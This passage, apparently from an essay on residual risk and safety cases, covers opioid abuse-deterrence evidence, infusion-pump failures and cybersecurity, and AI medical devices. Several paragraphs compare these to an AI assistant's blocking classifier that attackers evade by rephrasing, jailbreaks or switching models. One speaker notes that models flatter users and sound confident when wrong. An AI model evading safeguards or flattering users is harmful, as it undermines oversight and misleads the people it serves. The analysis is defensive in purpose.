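The company chooses δ, a number between 0 and 1, before the trial begins. It may also set a stricter margin than 15. Suppose the ordinary opioid scores 85 and the new tablet 65. The ordinary opioid is 35 points above neutral, and the new tablet removes 20 of those points, or 57%. If δ is 0.3, the tablet must remove more than 10.5 points, so it passes if the trial is large enough to rule out chance. The FDA acknowledges that researchers still need to work out how large a difference in liking matters clinically.

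An average can hide a minority who like the new tablet as much as the old one. The guidance therefore recommends a second analysis, such as testing whether more than half of the participants had a reduction in liking of at least δ. A tablet could pass even if nearly half had little or no reduction, which is a serious gap if those people are the most determined to abuse it. The trials generally exclude people who are physically dependent on opioids, who may be more persistent than recreational users. Participants also take what the researchers prepare, and can't spend weeks looking for a better method or buy a different drug.

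Category 4 studies begin after launch, and only they can show whether abuse, addiction, overdoses and deaths fall in the community. The FDA requires them for every opioid with an abuse-deterrent label. It asks for several studies that measure abuse overall and by each route, at least one of them in a high-risk population. But these studies are observational, so they can't easily separate the new tablet's effect from that of any changes in prescribing habits, policing or the supply of other drugs in the same years.

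In safety-case terms, the first three categories are substitutes for the fourth. The company measures blood levels because they may predict liking, and measures liking because it may predict abuse in the community. The guidance lists both relationships among topics that need more research, so in 2015 neither substitution had much support.

### What the label may claim

A company may use evidence from the first three categories to state on the label that a product has properties "expected to deter" abuse by particular routes. The label must add that abuse is still possible and that laboratory and clinical data may not fully predict what happens after approval. To claim that the product has reduced abuse, the company also needs post-market evidence. The FDA may require new wording if users learn to defeat the product or move to a more dangerous route. It also compares each new product with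 those already on the market, so a tablet that is easier to defeat than an approved one may not qualify for an abuse-deterrence claim.

OxyContin's 2010 label made no claim about deterrence. When Purdue applied to add one in September 2012, its evidence included a randomised, double-blind, single-centre trial of snorting in recreational users who were not dependent on opioids, according to an FDA memo. The label the FDA approved in April 2013 refers to "physicochemical properties expected to make abuse via injection difficult", as quoted in Citeline's *OxyContin Revised Labeling Expects Less Abuse Via Injection, Snorting*. The FDA had also reviewed early post-market data, but the label included only the laboratory and drug-liking results, according to Citeline's *OxyContin's Abuse-Deterrent Claims Strong, But Stronger Claims Possible*.

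The FDA also refused to approve generic copies of the original OxyContin because the old tablet had more potential for abuse. Evidence that the new tablet deterred abuse thus protected Purdue from competition, which gave the company a financial reason to produce that evidence.

Many prescribers misunderstood the term "abuse-deterrent" despite the cautious label. Worst Pills, Best Pills' *Reformulated OxyContin Fails to Show Less Abuse 10 Years After FDA Approval* (2021) describes a survey of 320 opioid prescribers. Nearly half wrongly thought these products were less addictive or had a proven effect on oral abuse. Only a third knew they were as addictive as other opioids. Some of the FDA's advisers discussed abandoning the term because prescribers took it to mean a safe opioid.

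### Ten years of data on OxyContin

Confidence in these products grew before the community data was available. In December 2012, a panel of FDA advisers considered Zohydro ER, another long-acting opioid, and recommended that the agency stop approving such drugs without deterrent properties. The FDA approved Zohydro ER anyway.

In October 2014 Purdue asked to strengthen OxyContin's label, and the FDA arranged a public meeting for its advisers to review the post-market studies. Purdue received the FDA's briefing papers the following June and withdrew the request, and the FDA cancelled the meeting. In 2016 the agency ordered a set of studies, and Purdue submitted the last of them in September 2019. The advisers finally met in September 2020, ten years after the new tablet's approval.

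They had four studies to consider. In the table, the sizes come from Worst Pills, Best Pills and the FDA's conclusions from Wolfe.

| Source of data | Size | FDA's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Survey of people entering addiction treatment or being assessed for it | Over 63,000 assessments | Non-oral abuse of OxyContin fell. The evidence that overall abuse fell was not compelling. |
| Second study at treatment centres | Over 63,000 assessments | Findings were mixed, with no compelling evidence of a meaningful reduction. |
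| Calls to poison centres about intentional exposure to opioids | Over 308,000 calls | Calls about OxyContin abuse fell, but there was no robust evidence that the new tablet was the reason. |
| Insurance claims of people who received OxyContin or another opioid | Nearly 958,000 people | The study did not show a lower risk of overdose among OxyContin patients overall. |

The studies followed trends from two years before the change to up to five years after it, and compared OxyContin with other opioids. The comparison matters because OxyContin abuse might have fallen without the new tablet. If abuse of OxyContin fell by 50% while abuse of similar drugs fell by 40%, most of the fall would probably have some other cause. The FDA's reviewers had difficulty separating the effect of the new tablet from the effects of other changes, such as those in doctors' prescribing habits.

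Purdue pointed out that overdoses fell among patients who received OxyContin alone. FDA staff agreed but replied that few patients took it without other opioids, as Bloomberg's *Reformulated OxyContin's benefit against abuse remains unclear a decade later* (2020) reports. Studying only these patients excludes the effects of other opioids, but there are too few of them for the result to be strong evidence about total overdoses. Bloomberg's *Abuse-Deterrent OxyContin's Benefit Unclear Years After Approval* adds that oral abuse rose slightly while snorting and injecting fell.

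The advisers voted 20 to 7 that the new tablet had meaningfully reduced abuse by non-oral routes. They voted 26 to 2 that the evidence did not show a meaningful reduction in overall abuse of OxyContin, and 26 to 1 that it did not show one in the risk of overdose. After ten years and more than a million records, the FDA had a fairly clear answer only to the question about non-oral abuse, the narrowest of the three. The last two votes don't establish that the tablet had no effect. Much of the discussion concerned the quality of the data and the difficulty of designing studies to answer the questions. Some members also wanted to know what would count as a "meaningful" reduction, according to Citeline's *OxyContin Abuse-Deterrent Postmarketing Data Are In. Now What?*.

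### Whether users switched to heroin

In a study of OxyContin abuse, someone who switches from OxyContin to heroin counts as a success. Annual US heroin deaths grew fivefold between 2010 and 2018, to almost 15,000. The timing fits OxyContin's reformulation, but many other things changed in those years.

Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2018), in *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes*, compared states to separate the effect of the reformulation from other causes. The new tablet replaced the old one everywhere at once, but some states had far more OxyContin misuse than others beforehand. If the new tablet drove people to heroin, heroin deaths should have risen most in the states with the most misuse. A cause that affected every state equally, such as a nationwide fall in the price of heroin, would not produce this pattern. They found that heroin deaths rose most in the high-misuse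 states and that the difference appeared immediately after the reformulation. They found less evidence that total opioid deaths fell in those states relative to the others.

Evans, Lieber and Power (2019) also found that the reformulation changed which opioids people overdosed on but had little short-term effect on the overall overdose rate.

This method can mislead if something else happened in the high-misuse states at the same time. Heroin dealers might have expanded there first for unrelated reasons, or those states might have closed more of the clinics that prescribed opioids freely. The Brillient Corporation review cites a 2020 paper by Wolff and colleagues at the FDA, who found no evidence that the reformulation contributed to increases in heroin use. The FDA's advisers agreed that switching had probably occurred but thought it would be hard to prove what caused it while the epidemic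 was changing so much.

In their working paper, Alpert and colleagues attributed "a substantial share" of the rise in heroin deaths to the reformulation. In the published article, they called the heroin epidemic "largely due" to it. The earlier wording is easier to defend. Comparing states can show that deaths rose more where misuse had been common, but we can only calculate the reformulation's share of the national rise by assuming what would have happened in every state without the new tablet.

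The effect may also change over time. Alpert told the American Economic Association that the new tablet might push existing users towards heroin but deter other people from starting to abuse opioids, in which case the early figures would be too pessimistic. Powell and Pacula (2020), in *The Evolving Consequences of Oxycontin Reformulation on Drug Overdoses*, looked at a longer period and concluded that the reformulation had led illicit drug markets to grow and change. A larger illicit market can harm people who never took OxyContin, so the long-term effect could instead be worse than the short-term one.

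Users had plenty of alternatives besides heroin. According to Wolfe's testimony, abuse-deterrent products made up only 2.2% of US opioid prescriptions at their peak in 2011, and 1.8% in 2019.

### Opana ER and the move to injection

Users of Opana ER, a long-acting form of the opioid oxymorphone, stayed with the drug but changed how they took it. Its manufacturer, Endo Pharmaceuticals, applied in July 2010 to sell a version that was harder to snort or inject. The FDA refused at first because it thought people could still defeat the tablet. It approved the tablet in December 2011 after concluding that the overall benefits outweighed the risks, but did not let the label call it abuse-deterrent.

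Endo stopped selling the original and asked the FDA to declare that it had done so for safety reasons. The same kind of finding had kept generic copies of the old OxyContin off the market. The FDA declined in 2013. It noted that one post-market investigation suggested the "troubling possibility" that injection accounted for a larger share of abuse with the new tablet than with the old one, and that this share was rising, but it then considered the data preliminary and inconclusive.

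State and local health agencies then began to notice outbreaks of HIV and hepatitis C among people who injected drugs. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention linked such outbreaks to Opana ER in 2015. It had linked abuse of the drug to a serious blood-clotting disorder in 2013.

In March 2017 the FDA asked its advisers whether the benefits of Opana ER still outweighed its risks. They heard evidence that injected oxymorphone is very potent but wears off quickly, so people injected it often. Each tablet was also expensive. These conditions encouraged people to share injection equipment, which spread the infections. The advisers voted 18 to 8 that the benefits no longer outweighed the risks. The minority argued that the drug was still an important option for patients who took it as prescribed.

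In June 2017 the FDA asked Endo to withdraw the drug, and Endo soon agreed. This was the first time the agency had taken steps to remove an opioid painkiller from sale because of the public health consequences of abuse. The drug still relieved pain, but under the Benefit-Risk Framework, harm to people outside the intended patient group had changed the overall conclusion.

The evidence for displacement is more direct here than for heroin, because health agencies traced infections to the injection of one product. The FDA had also warned in its 2015 guidance that a tablet that deters snorting but not injecting may lead people to inject, which carries a greater risk of infection. But four years passed between the first warning in the data and the request to withdraw the drug. A company or regulator that waits for conclusive evidence of displacement may allow considerable harm in the meantime.

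### Adding up the harm across routes

Suppose, hypothetically, that 1,000 people abuse a drug. Of these, 600 swallow it, with a 1% yearly risk of serious harm, 300 snort it, with a 2% risk, and 100 inject it, with a 10% risk. The expected harm is 6 + 6 + 10 = 22 cases a year. A new tablet then makes snorting impossible. The total depends on how many of the 300 people who snorted the drug start to inject it:

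| People who switch from snorting to injecting | Reduction in snorting | Serious harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (all 300 stop) | 100% | 16 cases |
| 60 (the other 240 stop) | 100% | 22 cases |
| 120 (the other 180 stop) | 100% | 28 cases |

A study that measured only snorting would show complete success in every row. Total harm falls only if the share of people who switch is smaller than the blocked route's risk divided by the new route's risk, which here is 2% divided by 10%, or one person in five. If the new route is less dangerous than the blocked one, the measure reduces harm even if everyone switches.

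The same condition applies to the AI assistant with a blocking classifier. Its developer can count the requests that the classifier stops, but an attacker might rephrase the request, use a rival's product or download a model that anyone can run. Blocking the attacker still helps if the alternative is much less capable. But if it is equally capable and nobody monitors it, the developer's figures will improve while the danger to the public stays the same or grows. An estimate of residual risk therefore has to include these other routes as well as the share of attempts that get past the classifier.

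Opioid researchers could look for displacement in death records, poison-centre calls and HIV diagnoses. An AI developer worried about a rare catastrophe can't wait for enough cases to measure displacement this way. It could instead run a trial in which the classifier is on for some testers and off for others, and all of them can pursue a dangerous goal by any route, including other companies' models. If both groups succeed equally often, the classifier has changed only the route testers take, however many requests it blocked.

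## Infusion pumps: residual risk and safety cases for medical devices

An infusion pump delivers a drug or nutrient into a patient's body at a programmed rate. Abuse-deterrent tablets fail because people work around them, but a pump more often fails because a part breaks or a nurse presses the wrong key, and engineers have long experience estimating how often such things happen. After a run of pump failures, the FDA began asking manufacturers for safety cases. An international standard, ISO 14971, gives device makers a procedure for recording the remaining risk. Safety cases and the standard both became harder to apply once hospitals connected their pumps to networks that an attacker could enter.

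### The failures of 2005 to 2009

US hospitals and other care providers had more than two million external infusion pumps in 2006, according to a market estimate in the FDA's *Infusion Pump Improvement Initiative* (2010). From 2005 to 2009 the agency received about 56,000 reports of adverse events involving pumps. They included more than 500 deaths, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *FDA Launches Initiative to Reduce Infusion Pump Risks* (2010). Manufacturers must report any death or serious injury that their device may have caused or contributed to, so a report does not prove that the pump was at fault. The reports also can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because nobody counted the infusions that went well.

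Manufacturers recalled pumps 87 times in those five years. The FDA put 14 of the recalls in Class I, its most serious category, where using the device has a reasonable probability of causing serious harm or death. Another 70 were in Class II, where the device may cause temporary or reversible harm, or where serious harm is unlikely. The problems affected many manufacturers and every type of pump.

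One software fault, known as key bounce, sometimes made a pump register a single press of the zero key as two, so a nurse who typed 10 could get 100. Some screens did not make clear whether to enter a patient's weight in pounds or kilograms. Some alarms stayed silent when something went wrong, and others sounded for no reason. Pump housings broke in routine use, batteries failed early, and a few pumps caught fire. Manufacturers sometimes reported the cause of a failure as "unknown", but later analyses traced many of these failures to design problems the manufacturers could have corrected before sale.

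The FDA had dealt with the failures one at a time, and the same problems kept coming back. Corrections could also take years. MD+DI, a trade publication, reports that Baxter did not expect to finish correcting its Colleague pumps until 2013. The FDA found this unacceptable because pumps with known safety problems would have stayed in use until then. In April 2010, it announced that it would ask all pump manufacturers for more design information before their pumps went on sale.

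### What the FDA wants in a pump's safety case

The FDA ran a trial of safety cases for infusion pumps before it settled its recommendations, according to its *Safety Assurance Case* (2014). It published the recommendations in *Infusion Pumps Total Product Life Cycle* (December 2014). They are not binding, and a manufacturer may use another approach that satisfies the law. Most new pumps reach the market through the 510(k) process, in which the manufacturer shows that its pump is as safe and effective as one already legally on sale. The FDA recommends that manufacturers present this information as a "safety assurance case", another name for a safety case. The FDA's definition of the term is close to that of the UK Ministry of Defence, whose standard it cites.

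The top claim is that the pump is safe for stated users under stated conditions. To support it, the manufacturer argues that it has dealt with the causes of four hazards: delivery errors, the wrong substance, contamination, and physical injuries such as burns or electric shocks. The FDA sorts example causes, such as kinked tubes and memory faults, into eight groups and expects the manufacturer to look for others. The things to consider include predictable misuse and deliberate security breaches.

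The FDA wants manufacturers to explain why their evidence is adequate and how confident they are that they have enough of it. After reviewing early safety cases, the agency also advised them to argue separately that their list of hazards is complete, which engineers call a confidence case. Manufacturers should also justify the limits they used to decide whether a control was good enough, and be able to trace every hazardous situation to at least one control and every control to a test on the final design. FDA reviewers then check the arguments against reports about pumps already in use.

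The manufacturer must treat its own safety controls as possible sources of harm. A control might fail to act, act too early or too late, stop too soon, or do something unsafe, or people might ignore it. The FDA's examples include warnings so frequent that nurses stop reading them, and dose limits so poorly suited to the treatment that nurses routinely bypass them. Similarly, a blocking classifier that stops too many legitimate requests could lead ordinary users to work around it, and the safety case for an AI model should cover this.

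A pump manufacturer must report a malfunction that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again, even if nobody was hurt this time. This duty applies even if the pump has a fail-safe feature. An AI developer with the same duty might have to report an attack that got past one safeguard before another stopped it. Such reports would give regulators evidence about individual safeguards before all of them failed together.

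It is hard to tell whether the safety cases made pumps safer. The FDA lists the 2014 guidance among the accomplishments of its pump initiative, but publishing guidance is not evidence that fewer patients were harmed.

### Over-infusion, worked through ISO 14971

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published the first edition of ISO 14971, its risk management standard for medical devices, in 2000. The current edition is *Medical devices* (ISO, 2019). It requires a manufacturer to write down its criteria for acceptable risk in a plan, but sets no acceptable level. Van Vroonhoven (2022) explains in *Risk management for medical devices and the new BS EN ISO 14971* that a manufacturer is more likely to judge residual risks objectively if it plans first. He recommends risk charts, which plot probability against severity, as an aid, but warns that a chart alone is not a criterion.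 The criteria also have to reflect regulations, technical standards and what is achievable with current technology.

The manufacturer then estimates each risk from the probability and severity of harm, and compares it with the criteria. If the risk is too high, the manufacturer considers controls in a fixed order. As Trevino explains in an outline of the standard, the manufacturer first tries to design the device so that the hazardous situation can't occur, and uses protective measures only if this isn't feasible. Warnings and training come last because they depend on people following them.

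The table follows one hazard, over-infusion caused by key bounce, through the rest of the process. A manufacturer would normally record it as a single row in a much longer table, but here that row's columns are listed vertically. All the figures are invented and based on the assumption that the user presses the zero key once each time they program the pump.

| Step | Entry for over-infusion caused by key bounce (invented figures) |
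|---|---|
| Estimate the risk | The pump doubles a zero in 1 of 10,000 programmings. Nurses notice 9 in 10 of these errors, and 1 in 5 of the rest causes serious injury. The risk is 2 serious injuries per million programmings. |
| Compare it with the criterion | The limit for one hazard is 0.1 per million, so the risk is unacceptable. |
| Control it by design | A new circuit ignores a second signal that arrives too soon after the first. Doubled zeros fall to 1 in 100,000 programmings, and the risk to 0.2 per million. |
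| Add a protective measure | The pump rejects any dose above a limit stored for each drug. This stops 4 in 5 of the remaining errors. |
| Add a warning | The manual tells nurses to read the dose back. The manufacturer claims no reduction in risk for this. |
| Verify the controls | A robot presses the zero key 300,000 times and gets no doubled zeros. In simulated use, the stored limits stop 400 of 500 tenfold errors. |
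| Judge the residual risk | The residual risk is 0.04 per million, which is acceptable. |
| Weigh it against benefit | This is unnecessary because the residual risk meets the criterion. |
| Check for new risks | The limit could delay an urgent high dose, and nurses could get used to overriding it. Each risk gets its own row. |
| Judge overall residual risk | The pump has 40 hazards, each with a residual risk of 0.04 per million, for a total of 1.6. The limit for the whole pump is 2, so the total is acceptable. |
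| Disclose what remains | The instructions warn that the pump can't catch a tenfold error for a drug with no stored limit. |

The robot test supports the figure for the new circuit fairly well. It recorded no doubled zeros in 300,000 presses, so by the same rule that applied to heart failure in the aficamten trial, the true rate is unlikely to be above about 1 in 100,000. But the keys will wear, so the manufacturer would also need to test old keypads.

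The figure for the stored limits is weaker because the manufacturer tested them on all tenfold errors, while the calculation requires the share they stop *among errors that nurses miss*. A tenfold dose of a drug with a wide range of normal doses may look reasonable to a nurse and also fall within the limit, which is the overlap between safeguards discussed in the first section. If the limits stopped only errors that nurses would have noticed, the residual risk would stay at 0.2 per million, twice the acceptable level.

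The choice of unit also affects how the result looks. Van Vroonhoven points out that manufacturers may express probability per use, per device, per hour or across a population. If hospitals programmed two million of these pumps once a day, 0.04 injuries per million programmings would mean about 29 serious injuries a year, and the overall figure of 1.6 would mean almost 1,200. A reader who sees only the rate per million may accept a risk that they would question if they saw the yearly total.

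Hazards that are each acceptable can add up to too much risk. In the example, each of the 40 hazards could reach its limit of 0.1 per million and still pass, but the total of 4 per million would be twice the limit for the whole pump. Manufacturers may therefore set a different criterion for overall residual risk, and must decide in advance how they will judge it. (The EU's AI Act also requires both judgements, for each hazard and overall, for high-risk AI systems.) If the total is too high, the manufacturer can add controls, modify the device, or restrict its use, for example by excluding vulnerable patients. If none of these is enough, it must abandon development, according to *Overall residual risk and the new ISO 14971*, from the British standards body BSI.

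Meeting the criteria may not be enough in Europe. As BSI's *ISO 14971:2019 Risk Management for Medical Devices* (2019) explains, European device law requires manufacturers to reduce all risks as far as possible, so the manufacturer in the example could not stop at 0.04 if it had a way to go lower. After the sale, the manufacturer must also collect information from pumps in use and revise its estimates, which is a larger task for devices whose software keeps changing.

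### How the FDA weighs a device's benefits

In ISO 14971, benefit mainly serves to justify a residual risk that fails the criteria. Suppose the manufacturer in the example could not reduce the risk below 0.5 injuries per million. It might still argue that the pump prevents more harm than it causes, since a nurse who gives fluids by hand cannot control very small volumes as precisely. The standard does not cover the decision to use the pump on a particular patient, which is up to the doctor and the patient.

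Under 510(k), the FDA mostly compares a new pump with an existing one. For devices that are riskier or unlike anything already on sale, it weighs benefits and risks more directly, using a published list of factors. Many of these factors also apply to drugs, including the size and duration of the benefit, the severity and likelihood of harm, the alternatives and the available precautions. Reviewers also consider how likely a patient is to benefit, the number of different harms, the risks patients say they would accept and, for a diagnostic test, what happens to people who get a false result.

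The FDA treats uncertainty as a separate factor. As with drugs, it accepts more uncertainty when patients have no good alternative. It may also accept more when the disease is too rare for a large trial, and less when the likely benefit is small. It also considers whether the manufacturer can answer the remaining questions after approval.

The approach works best if the uncertainty shrinks as data comes in. A manufacturer that sells thousands of pumps will learn how often the batteries fail. But five years without an attack on the pumps would be weak evidence that the sixth year will be free of attacks, because the first attack may come soon after somebody discovers how to carry it out.

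### The attack on Symbiq that nobody had seen

ISO 14971 covers some deliberate misuse. Manufacturers must consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning use they did not intend but that can result from readily predictable human behaviour. A patient at home tampering with a pump to get more painkiller might be an example. Van Vroonhoven distinguishes this from "abnormal use", a deliberate act, such as sabotage, that goes beyond what the manufacturer could reasonably prevent through the design of the controls and displays. Sabotage through a network is still the manufacturer's concern, because the standard's 2019 edition explicitly applies to data and system security. The table is hard to fill in for such sabotage because its first entry requires a probability.

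In 2015 the researcher Billy Rios found a vulnerability in Hospira's Symbiq infusion pump. Combined with weaknesses found earlier, it could let someone on a hospital's network control the pump remotely and change a patient's dose. ICS-CERT, a US government cybersecurity team, judged in its advisory *Hospira Symbiq Infusion System Vulnerability* (2015) that an attacker of medium skill could exploit the vulnerability. The team knew of no publicly available tool for doing so.

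The FDA's *Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities of Hospira Symbiq Infusion System* (31 July 2015) strongly encouraged hospitals to stop using the pump. Neither the agency nor Hospira knew of any patient harmed by an attack or any unauthorised access to a Symbiq pump in a hospital. The law firm Snell & Wilmer believed the FDA had never issued such a warning before (*FDA Issues Unprecedented Alert Over Medical Device Cyber Security Risk*). The decision was easier because Hospira was already withdrawing the pump for unrelated reasons, so hospitals would soon have had to replace it anyway.

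A probability based on past attacks would have been misleading. Suppose hospitals had used 10,000 pumps for five years, or 50,000 pump-years, without an attack. The rule that worked for the keypad would give an upper limit of about 1 attack per 17,000 pump-years. But the rule assumes that events happen independently and at a steady rate, and neither is true of attacks. Someone who learns how to control one pump can try the same method on every pump in the building that night, and publishing the method could raise the attack rate everywhere within days.

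Hospitals could protect the pumps from network attacks by disconnecting them while they waited for replacements, but this created a new risk. Staff would then have to update the drug library, whose stored dose limits are one of the pump's safeguards, by hand on each pump instead of over the network. The FDA and ICS-CERT both warned that this was laborious and prone to entry errors.

### Exploitability instead of probability

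The FDA's current guidance, *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), replaced a version from June 2025. The agency holds that nobody can quantify the likelihood of a cybersecurity incident from historical data or modelling. It asks manufacturers to assess exploitability instead, meaning how readily someone could use a vulnerability in the device or the system around it. It asks them to do so in a security risk assessment that is separate from the ISO 14971 safety assessment but connected to it.

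The manufacturer begins with a threat model. The FDA recommends assuming that an attacker already controls the hospital's network, so the manufacturer can't count on the hospital's defences. For each vulnerability, the manufacturer can either assume the worst case and add suitable controls, or justify a lower rating for the whole life of the device. It must be cautious about choosing the lower rating, because vulnerabilities usually get easier to exploit over time. If a tester hired by the manufacturer can exploit one now, outsiders are likely to become better able to do so later.

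The FDA does use records of past attacks, but only as evidence of danger. The US cybersecurity agency keeps a catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited, and manufacturers should design these out of their devices. Absence from the catalogue doesn't count as evidence that a vulnerability is less dangerous. This rule makes sense because attackers adapt, and an AI developer could apply it to jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to do what its safeguards should prevent.

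Manufacturers still have to document residual risk. The FDA accepts that no device can be completely secure, and wants the security report to include a conclusion about the risk that remains. If a manufacturer has only partly fixed a known vulnerability, it must treat exploitation as reasonably foreseeable. It may pass some of the risk to the hospital, for instance by relying on hospital staff to restrict network access, but only after giving the hospital the information it needs. Since 2023, US law has also required manufacturers of devices that can connect to the internet to submit a list of software components and plans for dealing with vulnerabilities.

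The main advantage of exploitability is that people can test it before anyone gets hurt. Rios could show that an attack on Symbiq was possible, and the FDA could act on that. To get a reliable attack rate, the agency would have had to wait for attacks. Using exploitability also gives manufacturers less opportunity to make a weak case look strong by choosing a very small probability that nobody can check.

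But exploitability ratings leave out motive, so a manufacturer could spend its effort on an easy attack that nobody wants to carry out, perhaps because there is nothing to gain, and neglect a harder one that criminals would pay for. The ratings can also leave out harm to patients. ICS-CERT gave the Symbiq vulnerability 7.1 on a standard ten-point scale. The formula combines how an attacker reaches the system, how difficult the attack is and what it could do to the system's data and operation, so a flaw in an office printer with the same ratings on those factors would also have scored 7.1.

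The manufacturer also can no longer add up all its risks. It can add 0.04 injuries per million programmings to the figures for 39 other hazards, but not an exploitability rating such as "medium skill". The FDA asks manufacturers to explain how they transfer security risks into the safety assessment, and some may assign a probability to each exploitability rating. The total would then look precise, although part of it came from an untested conversion. It would be more honest to report the security risks separately and state that the total excludes them.

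Hospitals deciding whether to disconnect their Symbiq pumps still had to compare the two kinds of risk. They could have done so by working out how likely an attack would have to be to change the decision, without estimating its actual probability. Suppose updating the pumps by hand would cause one extra serious injury every two years, and a successful attack would injure 50 people. Disconnecting the pumps prevents more injuries than it causes if the yearly chance of such an attack is above 0.5 divided by 50, or 1%. The hospital still has to judge whether the chance is above 1%, but this is easier than naming an exact figure, and other people can see what the decision depends on.

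An AI developer could use the same calculation to decide whether to release the assistant with its classifier. Red-team results would give the developer something like an exploitability rating, such as the skill and hours testers needed to get dangerous help. This is good evidence for deciding which weaknesses to fix first. To decide on release, the developer would also have to judge how many people with bad intentions have that skill and would put in those hours, which red teams can't measure. A pump's attackers at least need to get into a hospital's network, whereas anyone with an account can start testing the assistant's classifier.

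## AI medical devices whose software and setting change after approval

The manufacturer of an AI medical device measures how well one version of the software works, for one group of patients, with staff who use it in a certain way. After the sale, the manufacturer may retrain the software, hospitals with different patients may install it, and staff may stop paying attention to its warnings. Any of these changes can make the original evidence out of date, even if nobody is trying to defeat the device. The FDA can approve some software changes in advance, but it has no comparable procedure for changes in the patients or the staff.

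### A sepsis alarm in hundreds of hospitals

Sepsis occurs when the body's response to a severe infection damages its own organs. Early treatment saves lives, so many US hospitals use software that warns staff when a patient seems to be developing it. One of the most common programs comes from Epic, a company that sells electronic health records.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested the first version of Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospitals. About 7% of the stays involved sepsis. The model's area under the curve (AUC) was 0.63, meaning it had a 63% chance of scoring a random patient with sepsis higher than a random patient without it, compared with 50% for random guessing. At the alert threshold the researchers examined,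 the model raised an alert in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. Only about one alert in eight was for a patient who had sepsis.

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites AUCs at other hospitals ranging from 0.47 (slightly worse than chance) to 0.83 (good). Differences between the hospitals' patients probably explain only part of this range. The review *Transforming sepsis management* notes that measured performance also depends heavily on how researchers define sepsis and how common it is in their data.

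The first version used the same fixed formula everywhere. Epic released a second version in November 2022 that trains on each hospital's own records, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested it on 227,091 hospital stays in four US health systems and found AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92. Performance clearly improved but still varied a lot between institutions, and staff still got many alerts, most of them false. The study recommends that each hospital test the model on its own patients. Local training makes this testing more important, because each hospital now runs a slightly different model that nobody has tested elsewhere.

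### Changes the FDA approves in advance

Manufacturers normally have to make a new submission to the FDA before changing a device in a way that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. This is slow for software that improves with each round of training. The FDA therefore lets manufacturers submit a predetermined change control plan with the original application. Congress authorised these plans in December 2022, but according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the first plans appeared as early as 2020.

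The latest version of the FDA's guidance for AI devices, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), recommends a plan in three parts, as the December 2024 version did. The table applies these parts to a hypothetical device that reads patients' messages to a therapy app and alerts a clinician when someone seems to be in crisis.

| Part of the plan | What it covers | Invented entry for the crisis detector |
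|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Each specific change the manufacturer intends to make | Retrain the detector twice a year on new messages from adults with a prescription, to reduce false alarms. |
| Modification protocol | How the manufacturer will develop, test and release each change, with pass marks set in advance | Test each version on messages kept out of its training. Release it only if it catches at least 90% of crises and raises a false alarm for at most 1% of other users. |
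| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of each change, alone and combined, and how the protocol controls the risks | Retraining could make the detector miss more crises among people writing in a second language, so the protocol sets a separate pass mark for them. |

If the manufacturer makes a change that the plan describes, follows the protocol and meets the pass marks, it only has to document the change in its own records. The plan is optional, and *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) describes its benefit as not having to submit a new application for each covered change.

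*Final Guidance* (2025), an FDA webinar on the December 2024 version, describes three kinds of change that usually suit a plan: retraining on new data of the same type to improve accuracy, accepting the same kind of input from a new source, and adapting the device for a subgroup of the patients it already covers. The FDA prefers a short list of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. A plan may include automatic updates, but these are more complex to review, and officials suggested setting clear limits on how far they can go.

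No plan can cover a change to the device's intended use. The FDA also expects the device to stay within its approved indications (the conditions and patients it is for), with a few exceptions such as use with an additional compatible product. A retrained version that fails its pass mark also falls outside the plan, even though the plan mentions retraining. In most of these cases, the manufacturer will need a new submission.

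The officials gave the example of an imaging system that highlights possible cancers with the help of a drug. The manufacturer's plan allowed it to retrain the software to work faster, provided that accuracy did not fall below a set level. A version that was 20% faster and equally accurate therefore needed no new submission, but using the system with a different dose of the drug did, because the plan did not mention a different dose.

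The impact assessment has to compare each modified version with the original device, because small losses could otherwise accumulate. If each new version of the crisis detector were allowed to catch one percentage point fewer crises than the last, ten updates that each looked harmless could lower its detection rate from 90% to 80%.

A developer of AI safeguards could use a similar plan for its blocking classifier. When someone finds a new jailbreak, the developer may want to retrain the classifier within days, and a plan could specify in advance which tests the new version must pass. But the plan would cover only the developer's own changes, not changes in attackers' methods, just as a medical device's plan doesn't cover changes in a hospital's patients or staff.

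### The 2025 meeting on AI therapists

On 6 November 2025 the FDA asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee about mental-health devices that use generative AI. The agency had authorised more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices by then, but none used generative AI for mental health, according to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025). The committee did not consider general-purpose chatbots, although several speakers pointed out that many people already use them for psychological support.

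The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) describes a discussion centred on a hypothetical therapy app built on a large language model. A doctor prescribes the app to adults with major depression who are not in therapy. The patient in the scenario has repeatedly refused to see a therapist but is willing to try software. The committee thought such an app could give people earlier access to treatment, especially in rural areas, and help identify those who need more care.

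It also listed serious risks. The app might miss or misread signs that a patient was in danger, or invent unsafe advice. It might treat some groups of patients worse than others, expose private information, or encourage overuse. Its performance might drift as the model or its users changed. Anthony Becker, a military psychiatrist, told the committee that these models tend to agree with users even when that makes their answers less accurate, and to sound confident when they are wrong.

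Members wanted a clinician to examine each patient before prescribing the app and to agree on a plan in case symptoms got worse. They also discussed a single button for reaching human help, reminders of what the app is for, and limits on screen time. Some of these safeguards depend on people responding as intended. One speaker, Brooke Trainum, noted that clinicians often ignore frequent alerts, and committee member Tom Maddox argued that reminders alone would not stop people from trusting a machine too much. He thought regulators might have to limit what such systems are allowed to do.

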